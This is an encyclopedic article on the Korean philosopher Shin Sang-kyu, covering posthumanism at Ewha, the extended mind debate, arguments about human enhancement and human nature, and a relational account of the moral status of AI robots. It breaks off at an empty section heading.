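# Shin Sang-kyu on posthumanism, AI minds and the moral status of artificial agents

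## Shin's career and work on minds, machines and cyborgs

Shin Sang-kyu (신상규), who publishes in English as Sangkyu Shin, is a philosopher of mind at Ewha Womans University in Seoul. Shin writes, mostly in Korean, about where a mind begins and ends, technology that changes human beings, and what people owe to machines. Shin's main book, published in 2014, is about human enhancement, and a 2019 paper discusses the moral status of robots. Shin has also published work in the philosophy of mind, much of which is available to readers outside Korea only as abstracts.

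*Anti-brain centrism and the dilemma of functionalism* (Shin, 2011) lists Shin's affiliation as the Ewha Institute for the Humanities (이화인문과학원), and most of Shin's documented public activity has been at Ewha. Shin wrote an early popular book on artificial intelligence, 푸른 요정을 찾아서 ("In Search of the Blue Fairy"), translated Andy Clark's *Natural-Born Cyborgs* into Korean as 내추럴-본 사이보그, and taught a course on posthuman studies for K-MOOC, South Korea's public platform for open online courses.

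### Posthumanism at Ewha

Ewha had taken up these subjects before Shin's 2014 book came out. The university's Trans-Humanities Research Team planned a conference on humans and machines for June 2012. The organisers' call for papers, PhilEvents' *Human & Machine*, invited work on prostheses and implants, the ethics of enhancement, and encounters between people and human-like robots. The organisers also asked whether human beings are free to choose their bodies. Shin has no documented role in the conference, but the call includes many of the topics of Shin's later work.

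Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to exceed present human limits. Posthumanism is a family of views that question the idea that humans are a fixed, separate and central kind of being. Ranisch and Sorgner (2015) write in *Post- and Transhumanism* that posthumanism reconsiders what it means to be human, while transhumanism promotes human enhancement, the use of technology to raise human capacities beyond what health requires.

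The term "posthuman" can be confusing because transhumanists also use it, to mean a future being. Sorgner, in *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*, describes the transhuman as an intermediate form on the way to the posthuman, and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that many people would be better off becoming posthuman. A posthumanist can completely reject the ambition to become posthuman in this sense.

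The German philosopher Wolfgang Welsch gave a keynote in Seoul on 28 May 2014, at Ewha's conference "Mapping Trans- and Posthumanism as Fields of Discourses". Welsch (2014), in *Postmodernism*, argued that transhumanism is an updated humanism, because its supporters want to improve humans and take no interest in other living beings. He thought a real break with humanism required a new framework for thinking about humans, one that recognises their continuity with animals and the continuity between human and artificial intelligence. Pigeons abstract and generalise, and chimpanzees handle causal relations, so he concluded that rationality was never exclusive to humans. He argued that arrangements of silicon also perform intelligent operations, though he granted that machines, unlike animals, depend on humans to exist.

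Welsch also criticized posthumanists for relying on literary theory when they could have used biology, but some of the biology in the keynote is questionable. Welsch says the human embryo passes through fish, amphibian and reptile stages, and cites Ernst Haeckel's law that an individual's development repeats the evolution of its ancestors. Biologists abandoned that law long ago, though the continuity between humans and animals doesn't depend on it.

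Continuity in rationality does not settle questions of moral status, however, which is the standing of a being whose treatment matters morally for its own sake. Philosophers distinguish moral agents, who can do right or wrong, from moral patients, who can be wronged. A newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent. Philosophers disagree about whether anything could be an agent without being a patient, and the usual candidate is a capable robot that feels nothing. So a smartphone may share some of what people used to call reason, and help to end the idea of human uniqueness, without anyone being able to wrong it.

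The Ewha Institute for the Humanities published the proceedings of the 2014 conference. In September 2015 Ewha hosted the seventh Beyond Humanism Conference, and PhilEvents' *From Humanism to Post- and Transhumanism?* lists Shin first among six organisers. The keynote speakers were Stelarc, a performance artist who works on and with the body, and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who describes humans as informational organisms sharing an environment with artificial agents. Shin also drew on Floridi's work in a talk at a conference of the Academy of Mobility Humanities, *Post-apocalyptic Imagination in the Age of Extinction*. According to the academy's short report, Shin used it to discuss how information and communication technologies, by changing the environment, have changed the way people know things.

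The institute's foreign connections include a joint conference with the University of Paris 8 on digital subjects and posthumanism, reported in Ewha's English-language paper, *Ewha Voice*. Another link is to the English-language *Journal of Posthuman Studies*, edited by Stefan Lorenz Sorgner. Sorgner was one of the 2015 organisers and, according to his John Cabot University profile, is a research fellow of the Ewha institute.

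A national body, the Korea Post-Human Research Association, followed with its founding conference on technology and art, held at Ewha on 19 November 2022. Five institutes from Ewha, Konkuk, Hanyang, Sookmyung and Seoul National universities hosted it. The programme, Konkuk Institute of Body and Culture's *Korea Post-Human Research Association Inaugural Conference* (2022), lists Shin as moderator of the opening and of the closing general assembly. One session treated Bruno Latour, the French theorist who counted objects among the actors in social life, as a posthuman thinker.

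### The extended mind

Shin's work in the philosophy of mind starts from the question of where a human mind stops. A mind might depend on the world outside the skull in two ways. First, what a thought is about may depend on the person's surroundings. For example, someone who has only ever met water thinks about water, while a twin on a planet with a different but identical-looking liquid thinks about that liquid, even if the two people are alike in every inner respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* calls this externalism about mental content. Second, the physical things that carry a thought may lie partly outside the skull, which is externalism about the vehicles of content. The extended mind thesis is a view of this second kind, and it holds that tools outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind.

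Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued for the thesis in "The Extended Mind" (1998), using the video game Tetris as an early example. A player who wants to know whether a falling shape fits a gap can rotate it in imagination or press a button that rotates it on the screen. Clark and Chalmers cited measurements by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio showing that a quarter turn takes about a second in the imagination and about 300 milliseconds with the button, including the time to choose it. Players therefore press the button to find out where the shape goes as well as to put it there. If the player had a brain implant that rotated shapes as fast as the computer does, most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers saw no good reason to treat the button differently.

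They generalized this into the parity principle, under which a part of the world counts as part of the cognitive process if people would readily call what it does cognitive were it done in the head.

The famous case comes next. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything down in a notebook. Otto hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address, and goes there too. The argument has these steps:

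1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before recalling it. Nobody thinks that the belief came into existence at the moment of remembering.
2. The note does for Otto what the stored memory does for Inga. Together with the wish to see the exhibition, it explains why Otto walks to 53rd Street.
3. If doing that work is what makes a stored memory a belief, then Otto also believed it before opening the notebook.
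4. Part of what made up Otto's belief was therefore ink on paper.

Most notes would fail the test. Otto always carries his notebook, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. Clark and Chalmers added, with some hesitation, that he must have consciously endorsed each entry in the past. A reference book in a distant library meets none of these conditions. When a tool does qualify, Boghitoi's *Extending the Mind Conservatively* describes the result as a "coupled system", in which brain and tool act on each other.

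Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa attacked the word "coupled". 고인석 (Ko In-sok, 2012), writing in Korean, reviews their criticism, which began in 2001, in *How, and How Far, is the Mind to Be Extended?* Adams and Aizawa accuse the extended mind's defenders of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", the mistake of inferring that a thing is part of a process from the fact that it interacts with the process. One of their examples is the metal strip in a thermostat. The strip expands when the room warms up, so the two are tightly linked, but nobody would say that the strip's expansion spreads into the air of the room.

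This objection would be decisive against someone who argued from coupling alone, but the Otto argument infers that the notebook is part of the mind from the function it performs. Coupling matters only because a notebook lost in a drawer could not perform that function. Critics have therefore needed a further reason why a notebook cannot perform the function even when it seems to. Levy (2011), in *Neuroethics and the extended mind*, records two such reasons. The first is that external objects lack intrinsic intentionality. The marks in the notebook mean something only because people give them a meaning, whereas thoughts supposedly have theirs without help. The second is that notebooks, phones and abacuses may be too varied to show the regular causal patterns that a science of cognition needs.

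*There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* is a harder challenge for the defenders because it accepts their method. There is also a rival, internalist parity principle, and choosing between the two requires already having decided whether minds extend. If that is right, Otto's case can only illustrate the thesis, not prove it. Whether people with dementia still believe what they can no longer recall depends on what a mind is. In response to the long dispute, a Japanese research note, 神崎 (2024), *心の概念の概念工学としての「拡張された心理論」*, proposes asking what the concept of mind ought to be. The extended mind would then be conceptual engineering, the deliberate repair or invention of concepts, rather than a theory in cognitive science.

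### Shin on Shapiro and Clark

Vold points out in *The What And Where Of Mental States* that the parity argument usually rests on functionalism. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or a pain because of what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states, whatever it is made of. This is why paper can stand in for neurons. Shin's 2011 paper takes up this functionalist view.

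Researchers on "embodied cognition" reject what Shin's paper calls neo-Cartesian brain-centrism, the view that mental processes are simply brain processes. They give the body and the environment an essential role in thinking. Shin uses an old problem for functionalism to argue that two of these researchers, Lawrence Shapiro and Andy Clark, take opposing positions, though both reject brain-centrism.

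Ned Block raised this problem in 1978. A functionalist has to say how finely to describe the job a mental state does. On a loose description, far too many things have minds. Block imagined the population of China linked by radio so that each person played the part of a neuron, and doubted that the resulting system would feel anything. A tighter description, in terms of human nerves and bodies, excludes such cases but also excludes any intelligent creature built differently. Block called the loose version liberal and the tight one chauvinist.

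Shapiro argues that human mental processes depend on the particular human body. Human depth vision, for instance, uses two eyes a certain distance apart, and a creature with different eyes would have to see in a different way. Shin reads this as chauvinistic functionalism. Clark accepts that a notebook can serve as memory because the two fill the same role when that role is described broadly, and Shin reads this as a very liberal functionalism. Shapiro's reasons for including the body in the mind are therefore also reasons to doubt that a notebook could ever replace part of the mind.

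Clark had also noticed the tension and discussed it in "Pressing the Flesh" (2008). Shin adds that it repeats Block's dilemma, which makes it harder to dismiss as a difference of emphasis. In the paper's abstract, Shin takes neither side, but calling Clark's view "very liberal" points to a problem that others have pressed. Mark Sprevak argued in "Extended Cognition and Functionalism" (2009) that a functionalism loose enough to allow for Martian minds also allows far more external thinking than Clark wanted, and concluded that functionalism itself was in trouble.

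The choice between these positions also affects whether machines can think. If the liberal version is right, a computer with the right organisation thinks, whatever it is made of. But if mental processes depend on a human kind of body, a computer without one does not think as humans do, however well it talks. Consciousness remains a problem even for the liberal version, since Block designed the Chinese example to suggest that something could have the right organisation and no feelings. These implications follow from the positions Shin compares, but Shin does not mention machines in the abstract. Shin's own view of machine thought and consciousness may be in 푸른 요정을 찾아서, whose title recalls the fairy who makes Pinocchio a real boy, but no text of the book is openly available.

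### Natural-born cyborgs

Clark's *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), which Shin translated, argues that human brains are unusually plastic and that people have built tools into the way they think since long before electronics. A cyborg is a combination of organism and machine, and according to Clark it doesn't require implants. He observes that people wearing a wristwatch will say yes when asked whether they know the time, and only then look at it. In Clark's words, "the mind is just less and less in the head", and Publishers Weekly summarizes the book as saying that pretty much everyone is already a cyborg.

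Not everyone has welcomed the merger of humans and technology. Neil Levy opens his review of Clark's book *Natural-Born Cyborgs* with Plato's story of an Egyptian king who refuses the gift of writing because people who rely on it will let their memories weaken and mistake the appearance of knowledge for knowledge. Levy notes that this worry still resonates. The story also supports Clark a little, since few people today think of writing as an alien device.

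The cyborg claim, that humans have remade themselves with tools for thousands of years, can be true even if the extended mind thesis is false. Adams and Aizawa could accept it and still insist that all the thinking went on inside people's heads. Translating a book also doesn't mean endorsing it. In a 2011 paper, the documented contribution to the Korean debate on the extended mind (확장된 마음), Shin explains where Clark's theory stands and identifies its drawback, but does not adopt it.

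If the stronger thesis were true, it would have moral consequences. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) published an essay on whether people would then have obligations to the parts of a mind that lie outside the skull. Stealing Otto's notebook would look less like theft and more like injuring his brain. The notebook still wouldn't be a moral patient, because it would matter only for Otto's sake. Showing that a robot matters for its own sake would take a different argument.

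The historical claim is more directly relevant to enhancement. Welsch told the 2014 conference that human nature had never been constant and that a continuing series of enhancements was almost natural to human beings. Anyone who accepts that, or Clark's version of it, cannot object to a new technology merely because it changes what humans are, though they can still object that it changes them for the worse.

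## Human enhancement and human nature in Shin's work of 2014

Few people object to eyeglasses, music lessons or a fitness routine, although all of them raise human capacities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) begins with examples like these and then lists the questions philosophers dispute: how far doctors may go beyond treating the sick, what parents may do in having and raising children, what counts as fair in sport and war, and whether technology could improve moral agency. Some critics worry more broadly that enhancement could change human nature, and that such a change would destroy human dignity.

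Shin worked on that worry for several years. In a Korean paper of 2013, Shin criticised the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama, one of the best-known opponents of enhancement. In 2014 Shin published the book 호모 사피엔스의 미래 ("The Future of Homo Sapiens"), subtitled "The Posthuman and Transhumanism". Another Korean scholar has since referred readers to it as Shin's major work in the field. In the same year, Shin (2014) made the ethical argument in English in *The ethical implications of human nature and posthumanity*, published in the philosophy journal *Metodo*.

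In the *Metodo* paper, Shin challenges the claim that altering human nature with advanced technology will violate moral values, including dignity. Shin distinguishes three roles human nature can play in ethics. It can be a condition of practical rationality and moral agency (HN1), a limit on what morality can feasibly require (HN2), or a constraint on what is good for humans (HN3). Shin finds that each role yields "partially good reasons" against enhancement, but none yields a sufficient reason against enhancement in general.

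Shin's abstract contains the definitions and the conclusion but not the reasoning that connects them. Readers can still reconstruct the likely objections and replies from the definitions and the Korean dispute over Fukuyama.

### Fukuyama's case against changing human nature

Opponents of enhancement are often called bioconservatives. In *A critical appraisal of bioconservatism in human enhancement debate*, 추병완 (Choo Byung-wan, 2015) divides their position into a moral claim, that enhancement may violate something intrinsically valuable about human nature, and a political claim, that governments should ban or severely restrict it. Someone can accept much of the moral claim and still reject a ban.

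Fukuyama accepts both. According to 이채리 (Lee Chae-ri, 2014), in *인간 향상과 인간의 본성*, what sets him apart is that he argues from human nature, while other bioconservatives lean on religion or on the charge that enhancement dehumanises people. By human nature Fukuyama means the whole set of behaviours and traits that are innate and universal in the species. Lee finds three arguments in his book *Our Posthuman Future* (2002):

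- **Morality.** People's sense of right and wrong grows out of natural feelings such as fear, guilt, anger and shame. Murder is wrong because humans want to live and recoil from killing. If technology changes those feelings, it changes morality.
- **Equality.** All people share a human essence, which Fukuyama calls "Factor X", and they have equal rights because they share it. Enhancement would break up the essence and leave unenhanced people with no ground for demanding equal treatment.
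- **Interdependence.** Human traits hang together, so nobody can remove the bad ones and keep the good. Without violence people could not defend themselves, and without jealousy they could not love.

These arguments use human nature in several different ways, which Shin's three roles allow us to examine separately. A medically safe drug that permanently removes the capacity for anger can serve as an example for all three, though the example is not Shin's own.

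### Human nature as a condition of moral agency (HN1)

Moral agents can weigh reasons, act on them and answer for what they have done. In the HN1 sense, "human nature" means whatever makes humans able to do this. The resulting objection to enhancement is that a technology that damaged these capacities would leave beings to whom right and wrong no longer applied.

백종현 (Paek Chong-Hyon, 2015), in *Confused Concepts of Human Beings & Problems of post-Humanism*, holds that the strongest ground of human dignity is people's capacity to take responsibility for their actions, which rests on the autonomy of reason. If so, an enhancement threatens dignity when it threatens this capacity, and a person with artificial limbs and a redesigned immune system has lost no dignity. A known difficulty for such accounts is that most people credit newborn babies with dignity, although babies are not yet agents.

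The objection has force in some cases. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in *The Future of Human Nature* that a person whose parents had chosen their genes might be unable to see themselves as the sole author of their own life. This is a serious worry about agency, but it concerns what parents do to children and doesn't apply to an adult who chooses sharper hearing. Some enhancements might even strengthen agency, for example by helping people concentrate or resist an impulse, and then HN1 would count in their favour.

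Whether the anger drug harms agency depends on psychology. Lee reports Fukuyama's view that moral choice needs feelings such as pride, anger, shame and compassion as well as reason. Someone without anger might be slow to notice an insult or an injustice, and easy to exploit. But the Roman Stoic Seneca thought that anger spoils judgement and that a good person can punish wrongs without it. If Seneca was right, the drug leaves agency intact. Otherwise, HN1 gives a good reason to refuse this drug, but no reason to refuse better night vision.

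### Human nature as a limit on morality (HN2)

No sensible moral rule requires people to love every stranger as much as their own children, because people can't do that. HN2 is human nature as a limit on what morality can require. An opponent of enhancement can argue that existing moral rules suit people's current limits and might not suit different ones. If only some people changed, the rules might suit some people and not others.

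Lee reports a reply from the American philosopher Allen Buchanan, who compares human nature to a painter's canvas. Its size and material constrain the picture, but it doesn't follow that the painter must never change the canvas. Likewise, a limit on morality need not be valuable in itself. In Lee's account, Jeff McMahan goes further and suggests that people with more empathy and better control of their emotions could live by higher moral standards than selfishness and aggression now allow.

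Lee also argues that Fukuyama, who sees a change in morality through enhancement as a threat, has no basis for calling the new morality worse. Suppose that human nature A produces morality A, and that enhancement turns it into nature B, which produces morality B. If morality simply comes from nature, as Fukuyama says, then morality B is as genuine as morality A and looks immoral only by the older standard. To call it worse, he would need a standard that does not depend on human nature, and his theory doesn't provide one. He also can't condemn past practices such as slave markets and gladiatorial games by pointing to human desires, because those practices grew out of human desires too.

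This argument works well against Fukuyama, but it doesn't show that changing human nature is safe. People deciding today whether to take a drug have to use today's moral standards. If a treatment made everyone indifferent to cruelty, they would presumably be content afterwards, but that is no reason to take it now. HN2 therefore leaves a partial objection to changes that are independently wrong by today's moral standards.

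The anger drug would certainly shift the limits. Many legal systems punish a killing in sudden rage less severely than a planned one, partly because they assume that ordinary people can't always control themselves. Once the drug was available, a court might ask why the killer hadn't taken it. Some people would welcome that as progress, while others would feel pressured to medicate themselves, and the old limit doesn't settle who is right.

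### Human nature as a constraint on the good (HN3)

What is good for a creature depends in part on what kind of creature it is. Solitude, for example, suits a tiger but harms most people. Human nature in the HN3 sense restricts what can count as a good human life. The objection is that enhancement could cut people off from what makes their lives go well.

The oldest and most demanding version of this objection rests on a teleological metaphysics, in which a thing's nature directs it towards its proper good. As *human nature and the transhuman* (2026) explains, Aristotle and the Stoics based ethics on this metaphysics. On this view, impeding or violating a thing's nature is an evil, and transhumanism is impermissible because it would replace human nature instead of fulfilling it. Anyone who rejects the metaphysics has to find the good elsewhere, such as in consequences, as utilitarians do,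 or in autonomy, as Kantians do.

Shin was probably familiar with arguments from natural purpose. According to the author's note to a later paper, Shin's doctoral thesis at the University of Texas at Austin (2003) was on teleological semantics, a family of theories that explain what a thought is about by its natural function. Getting from function to goodness requires a further argument. Aggression may well have had a function in human evolution, but that doesn't make it good for anyone now. Buchanan argued in "Human Nature and Enhancement" (2009) that people already judge some parts of human nature to be bad, so they must have an idea of the good that doesn't simply come from human nature.

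Even without the metaphysics, HN3 can support an objection to some enhancements. If a good life for humans includes friendship, an enhancement that made people indifferent to company would deprive them of something valuable. But the objection depends on which good would be lost, and many enhancements threaten none. Even a strict Aristotelian could accept some of them. A better memory could help a rational animal reason, and that looks more like fulfilling human nature than replacing it.

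The anger drug is a harder case for HN3 than for the other two roles. Part of caring about a friend is being angry when someone mistreats them, and a person who could only note the mistreatment calmly may be missing something. But for a man who has already lost his family because of his rages, the drug might be the only way back to friendship, so whether giving up anger is worth accepting depends on the person's life.

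### Equality and Factor X

Fukuyama's argument from equality doesn't fit neatly under any of the three roles. He says that Factor X comes from human nature as a whole and is not reason, language or sociability alone. Using Shin's distinctions, one can reply by asking what Factor X does.

If Factor X matters because it makes people moral agents, it belongs under HN1, and enhanced people who can still reason and answer for their actions have it too, so nobody loses any standing. If it matters for no further reason, Fukuyama is only asserting that membership of the species confers rights. Lee tests that idea with a visitor from another planet who is conscious, has feelings and behaves morally. The visitor has no Factor X, so on Fukuyama's account people could enslave or eat it.

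Lee also objects that if equal rights depend on Factor X, and enhancement destroys it, then the enhanced people should be the ones to lose their rights. Fukuyama fears the opposite, a genetic upper class that exploits everyone else. To get that result he has to assume that superior natures bring superior rights, and with that assumption his argument no longer needs Factor X. Most people reject the assumption, since they don't think a brilliant surgeon has a stronger right to life than an unskilled labourer. Lee (2013), in *Critical Study of the Fear about Posthuman*, traces the fear that posthumans would slaughter ordinary people to the same mistaken belief that moral status follows superiority.

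The reply concerns what would be justified, but Lee concedes that a genetic upper class could still oppress others without justification. A philosophical argument would do little to protect those people.

### Whether the three objections work together

Shin concludes that none of HN1, HN2 and HN3 offers a sufficient reason to object to enhancement in general. An opponent might answer that the three reasons could be sufficient together. This is right for a particular enhancement. For example, a small loss of moral sensitivity and some damage to friendship could together outweigh the benefits of the anger drug, even if neither would alone.

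However, combining them does not produce an objection to enhancement in general. Such an objection has to cover every enhancement, but slightly better night vision seems to harm neither agency nor the human good, and no moral rule depends on people seeing poorly in the dark. The roles can also conflict, since a drug that weakened friendship might make people fairer.

The general objection could still hold if every human trait were tied to every other. Even better night vision might then eventually damage compassion or judgement, and the partial objections would apply to every enhancement. Lee cites Shin's 2013 paper for the criticism that Fukuyama offers this interdependence as a speculative hypothesis without support from biology. Lee adds that medicine changes human traits all the time. On Fukuyama's view, surgery that extended patients' lives should also have reduced their genius or sympathy,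 but nobody has reported such an effect.

A weaker form of interdependence is surely correct, since drugs have side effects that nobody predicted. Buchanan takes this as a reason to go slowly and carefully, and even Fukuyama admits that the mere possibility of unintended results can't justify never trying.

Another weakness in Shin's argument is that it proceeds by elimination, so it works only if its list is complete. Some objections to enhancement don't use human nature in any of the three ways. Lee mentions the bioethicists Leon Kass and Dónal O'Mathúna, who regard human dignity as sacred. The Ewha institute translated an essay by O'Mathúna for a Korean collection in 2013, so Shin's colleagues knew his view. Someone who believes God gave humans their form can accept everything Shin says about HN1 to HN3 and still object to enhancement.

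### A Korean defence of human nature

Other critics think "human nature" is a useless idea. *Human nature in the posthuman era* (2015), a paper in the Korean journal *Cheolhak*, answers two such challenges. It describes the first as the widespread belief that no concept of human nature fits the known facts about human beings, and the second as the objection that even a scientifically respectable concept would contribute nothing to the ethics of enhancement. The paper compares traditional and modern accounts, looks for what the modern ones have in common, and concludes that a concept compatible with the human sciences is possible and has some role in normative argument.

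This position fits well with Shin's, although it sounds opposed to it. Shin also gives human nature a role, because HN1 to HN3 all produce reasons that carry some weight. If the sceptics were right that human nature does not exist, at least HN3 would be undermined, and Shin's verdict would be too generous to the opponents of enhancement. The *Cheolhak* paper therefore helps to defend the "partially good" half of the verdict. It would conflict with the other half only if the role it defends were strong enough to rule out enhancement altogether, and "some role" is a much weaker claim.

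### From prohibition to democratic control

If human nature gives no reason to reject all enhancement, people still have to decide which enhancements to allow and on what terms. Shin (2017), in *Transhumanism and the Biopolitics of Human Enhancement*, argues that this is the more important question. The debate between transhumanists and bioconservatives had centred on whether there was any principled reason for a ban. Shin wants to replace it with one between libertarian transhumanists, who would leave enhancement largely to individual choice, and techno-progressives, who want democratic control over how the technologies develop and who benefits from them. Shin sides with the techno-progressives.

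Shin accepts enhancement in principle but does not trust the market to distribute it, a position between the two camps of the older debate. Shin distinguishes two senses of autonomy and uses them to reconsider how autonomy relates to social justice. One section of the paper covers the authenticity of autonomy and another covers autonomy and inequality, followed by an epilogue on democratic governance.

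The anger drug, again an illustration that is not Shin's, shows why a libertarian might need an answer here. Suppose a call centre offers the drug to its staff. Nobody forces them to take it, but those who refuse get worse shifts and then lose their jobs to calmer colleagues. Each worker who takes it has consented, in that they could have refused. But whether the choice was really theirs depends less on human nature than on how badly they need the work.

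## From AlphaGo to a relational account of robots' moral status, 2016 to the present

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one in Seoul. Korean writers still cite the match as changing how people see themselves. 김 (2026), in *'AI 패닉' 빠진 시대를 사는 문학인들의 고민*, groups it with the arrival of ChatGPT in 2022 and Anthropic's model Mythos in 2026 as turning points that have left humanity feeling smaller than ever.

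Over the next three years Shin published a paper on whether AI can act morally and another on whether it has moral status.

### Machines as moral agents

In 2017, Shin published "Can Artificial Intelligence be an Autonomous Moral Agent?" in the Korean journal *Cheolhak*. Shin's answer isn't clear from the title, but other work shows what the options were.

Luciano Floridi, whose work Shin has used elsewhere, gave a permissive answer. He and Jeff Sanders argued in "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004) that a system is a moral agent, even without feelings, if it interacts with its surroundings, can act without outside prompting, can adapt its own rules, and can do moral good or harm. Mok Kwangsu (2017), explaining Floridi's wider theory to Korean readers, describes it as centred on moral patients, meaning that ethics begins with whatever an action affects.

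*Can Artificial Intelligence Be an Autonomous Entity?* (2017), published in the next issue of *Cheolhak*, gave a much stricter answer. It separates whether AI could be autonomous from whether people should make it so. It concludes that AI cannot have autonomy in Kant's sense, which means living by a moral law that one's own reason lays down. Using the philosopher John Christman's account of autonomy, it adds that giving autonomy to AI or robots would be wrong because of the risks. Kim Nam-ho (2017) also sets a strict requirement, a "strong first-person perspective", which is roughly the ability to think of oneself as oneself. He uses it to argue against Andy Clark that a self extended into notebooks and phones is at best a metaphor and cannot be responsible for what it does.

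These answers concern what a machine can be responsible for and leave open whether anyone can wrong it. Shin moved from agency to moral status between 2017 and 2019. According to a Japanese survey by 猪ノ原 (2022), the international debate also began with robots' responsibility and only later turned to what people might owe to robots.

### From emotional interaction to moral status

Shin made the argument about moral status in *인공지능의 도덕적 지위와 관계론적 접근* (2019), "The Moral Standings of Artificial Intelligence and A Relational Approach". Shin was not the first in Korea to connect these subjects, as Kim Gwang-yeon (2018) had already discussed AI, moral status and a relationship-centred ethics together. The abstract of Shin's paper gives the argument in outline:

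1. Humans and AI robots may be able to interact emotionally.
2. To recognise such an interaction is to recognise some kind of alterity relation, in which a person meets the machine as an other and not as a mere tool.
3. To recognise that relation is to give the machine a certain moral status.
4. The standard view, realism, makes moral status depend on whether the robot actually has emotion or consciousness.
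5. Realism runs into limits when people apply it to AI robots.
6. Philosophers should therefore move to a relational approach like that of Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna.

*Interpreting Ordinary Uses of Psychological and Moral Terms in the AI* (Noh 2023) gives some support to the starting point by observing that ordinary people respond emotionally to AI robots, explain their behaviour in psychological terms and treat them as moral patients.

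The term "alterity relation" comes from the American philosopher Don Ihde, who contrasted it with the way people use glasses. People look through their glasses and forget them, but they look at a robot with a face and a voice and talk to it. Otto's notebook, in the extended mind debate, is like the glasses, and if it is part of Otto, he can't also relate to it as someone else.

The move from alterity to moral status is the weakest part of the outline. Lee Sedol met AlphaGo as an opponent, and some of its moves astonished him, but hardly anyone would say that switching it off could have wronged it, so being an other in that sense isn't enough for moral status. Emotional interaction adds something, because a person who comforts a robot, or feels guilty for shouting at it, treats it as something that can be hurt.

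But people can treat something that way and be wrong. Readers cry over Anna Karenina without thinking that Tolstoy harmed anyone. A realist will say that the owner's feelings are real but the robot's may not be, so there may have been no emotional *inter*action to recognise. Shin's argument therefore depends on the case against realism.

### The case against realism

Shin's abstract refers to realism's limits without listing them. Coeckelbergh and the American philosopher David Gunkel have set out their own objections to realism, most recently in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (Gunkel and Coeckelbergh 2025). They call realism the properties approach and reduce it to a short argument: a certain property is sufficient for moral status, this entity has the property, so it has moral status.

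They doubt that anyone can establish either premise, because philosophers disagree about which property matters and nobody can directly observe whether another being has it. They also ask what entitles humans to rank themselves highest and judge everyone else, given how often people have used a lack of "rationality" to justify abusing others.

Checking is especially hard with machines. A dog's yelp is good evidence of pain because dogs have nervous systems and an evolutionary history much like ours. A robot may yelp because an engineer wanted it to, and an AI trained on human writing would probably talk about feelings whether or not it had any. In *Towards a social-relational approach*, part of a 2010 paper on robot rights, Coeckelbergh responds by dropping the demand for certain knowledge of a robot's real features. He relies instead on how its features appear to people within a concrete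 relation and the society around it.

Realists can reply that a fact is still a fact when nobody knows it. The American philosopher Jeff Sebo argues in *The Moral Circle* (2025) that people should give a being some moral weight if there is a realistic chance that it is sentient. Anthropic used similar reasoning in 2025 when it let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, while saying that it was highly uncertain about their moral status. Researchers led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long have listed features that scientific theories associate with consciousness, so that they can check a system's design for these features rather than rely only on what it says.

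This is a good answer to the problem of checking, but realists still disagree about which property to check for. Sebo looks for sentience. *On the moral status of AI entities and robots* (2026), which criticises the relational approach directly, emphasises rationality, intelligence, autonomy and self-awareness. A clever machine that felt nothing might meet those criteria better than a mouse in pain.

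Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also make the more radical claim that people first treat others as mattering and then "find" the properties that seem to justify it, the reverse of the order realists assume. This is often true, but surgery on newborns is a counterexample. Until the 1980s surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors doubted that newborns felt pain as adults do. These babies had relationships, since their parents loved them and the law protected them. Evidence about pain helped to change the practice.

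A relationalist could say that the evidence had this effect only because people already cared about babies, and that similar evidence about fish has changed much less. That may explain why people listened, but it doesn't explain the doctors' factual mistake about the babies.

In a related criticism, Henrik Skaug Sætra calls relationalism a camouflaged properties approach, because how people relate to something depends on what it is like. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that the properties approach is really relationalism in disguise. They say they never meant to abolish properties and treat them as features that appear within a relationship, but the babies' pain existed before it appeared to the surgeons.

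### How status grows with a form of life

Shin proposes a relational view in which people construct a being's moral status through everyday experience and concrete interactions with it, before science or philosophy sorts it into a category. On this view, a change in moral status means that those relations have grown and a new form of life has developed.

In his later work, Ludwig Wittgenstein used "form of life" to mean the shared activities that give words their meaning. In *The Moral Standing of Machines* (2013), Coeckelbergh asks what makes it possible to ascribe moral status at all. He argues that by the time someone calls a robot "just a machine", their language, habits and technology have already shaped what they see. Gunkel starts instead from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that another person's face makes a demand on us before we know anything about them. Shin adopts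 Coeckelbergh's approach, although the talk of alterity also resembles Gunkel's.

An example shows how the two views differ. Suppose a widow in Daegu has lived for six years with a care robot, which she has named. It reminds her to take her pills and asks how she slept. When the city's contract ends, a technician takes the robot away and scraps it, and she grieves.

A realist asks whether the robot felt anything. If it didn't, the technician wronged only the widow, much as if he had thrown away her wedding photographs. If it did, he may have wronged the robot too, whether or not the widow cared about it.

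A relationalist asks what happened during the six years. If the neighbours greeted the robot by name and the grandchildren apologised when they bumped into it, it already had a place in their lives that a washing machine doesn't have, and "disposal" is the wrong word for what the technician did. But the widow's grief alone can't establish that the robot had such a place, because a form of life is shared. If everyone else thought of the robot as an appliance, its status was at most beginning to develop.

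The city still has to decide what to do with its other robots. Barrow, in *Thinking unwise*, argues that Gunkel's version of relationalism can't give people enough guidance because it works case by case. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity*, try to supply a test. They assess how hard a robot would be to replace in its social network by how embedded it is in people's interactions, how much they depend on its functions, and how attached they are to it. The widow's robot would score highly, but so might a phone, and a high score could mean only that scrapping the robot would hurt people.

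Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), a Korean team, tested a small part of the theory in online experiments. They found that interacting with AI-generated art had no significant effect on how people saw the moral standing of the system that made it. A few minutes with pictures is a weak test of an idea about whole ways of living, but the result suggests that contact with a machine isn't enough to change those views.

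### Neglected beings

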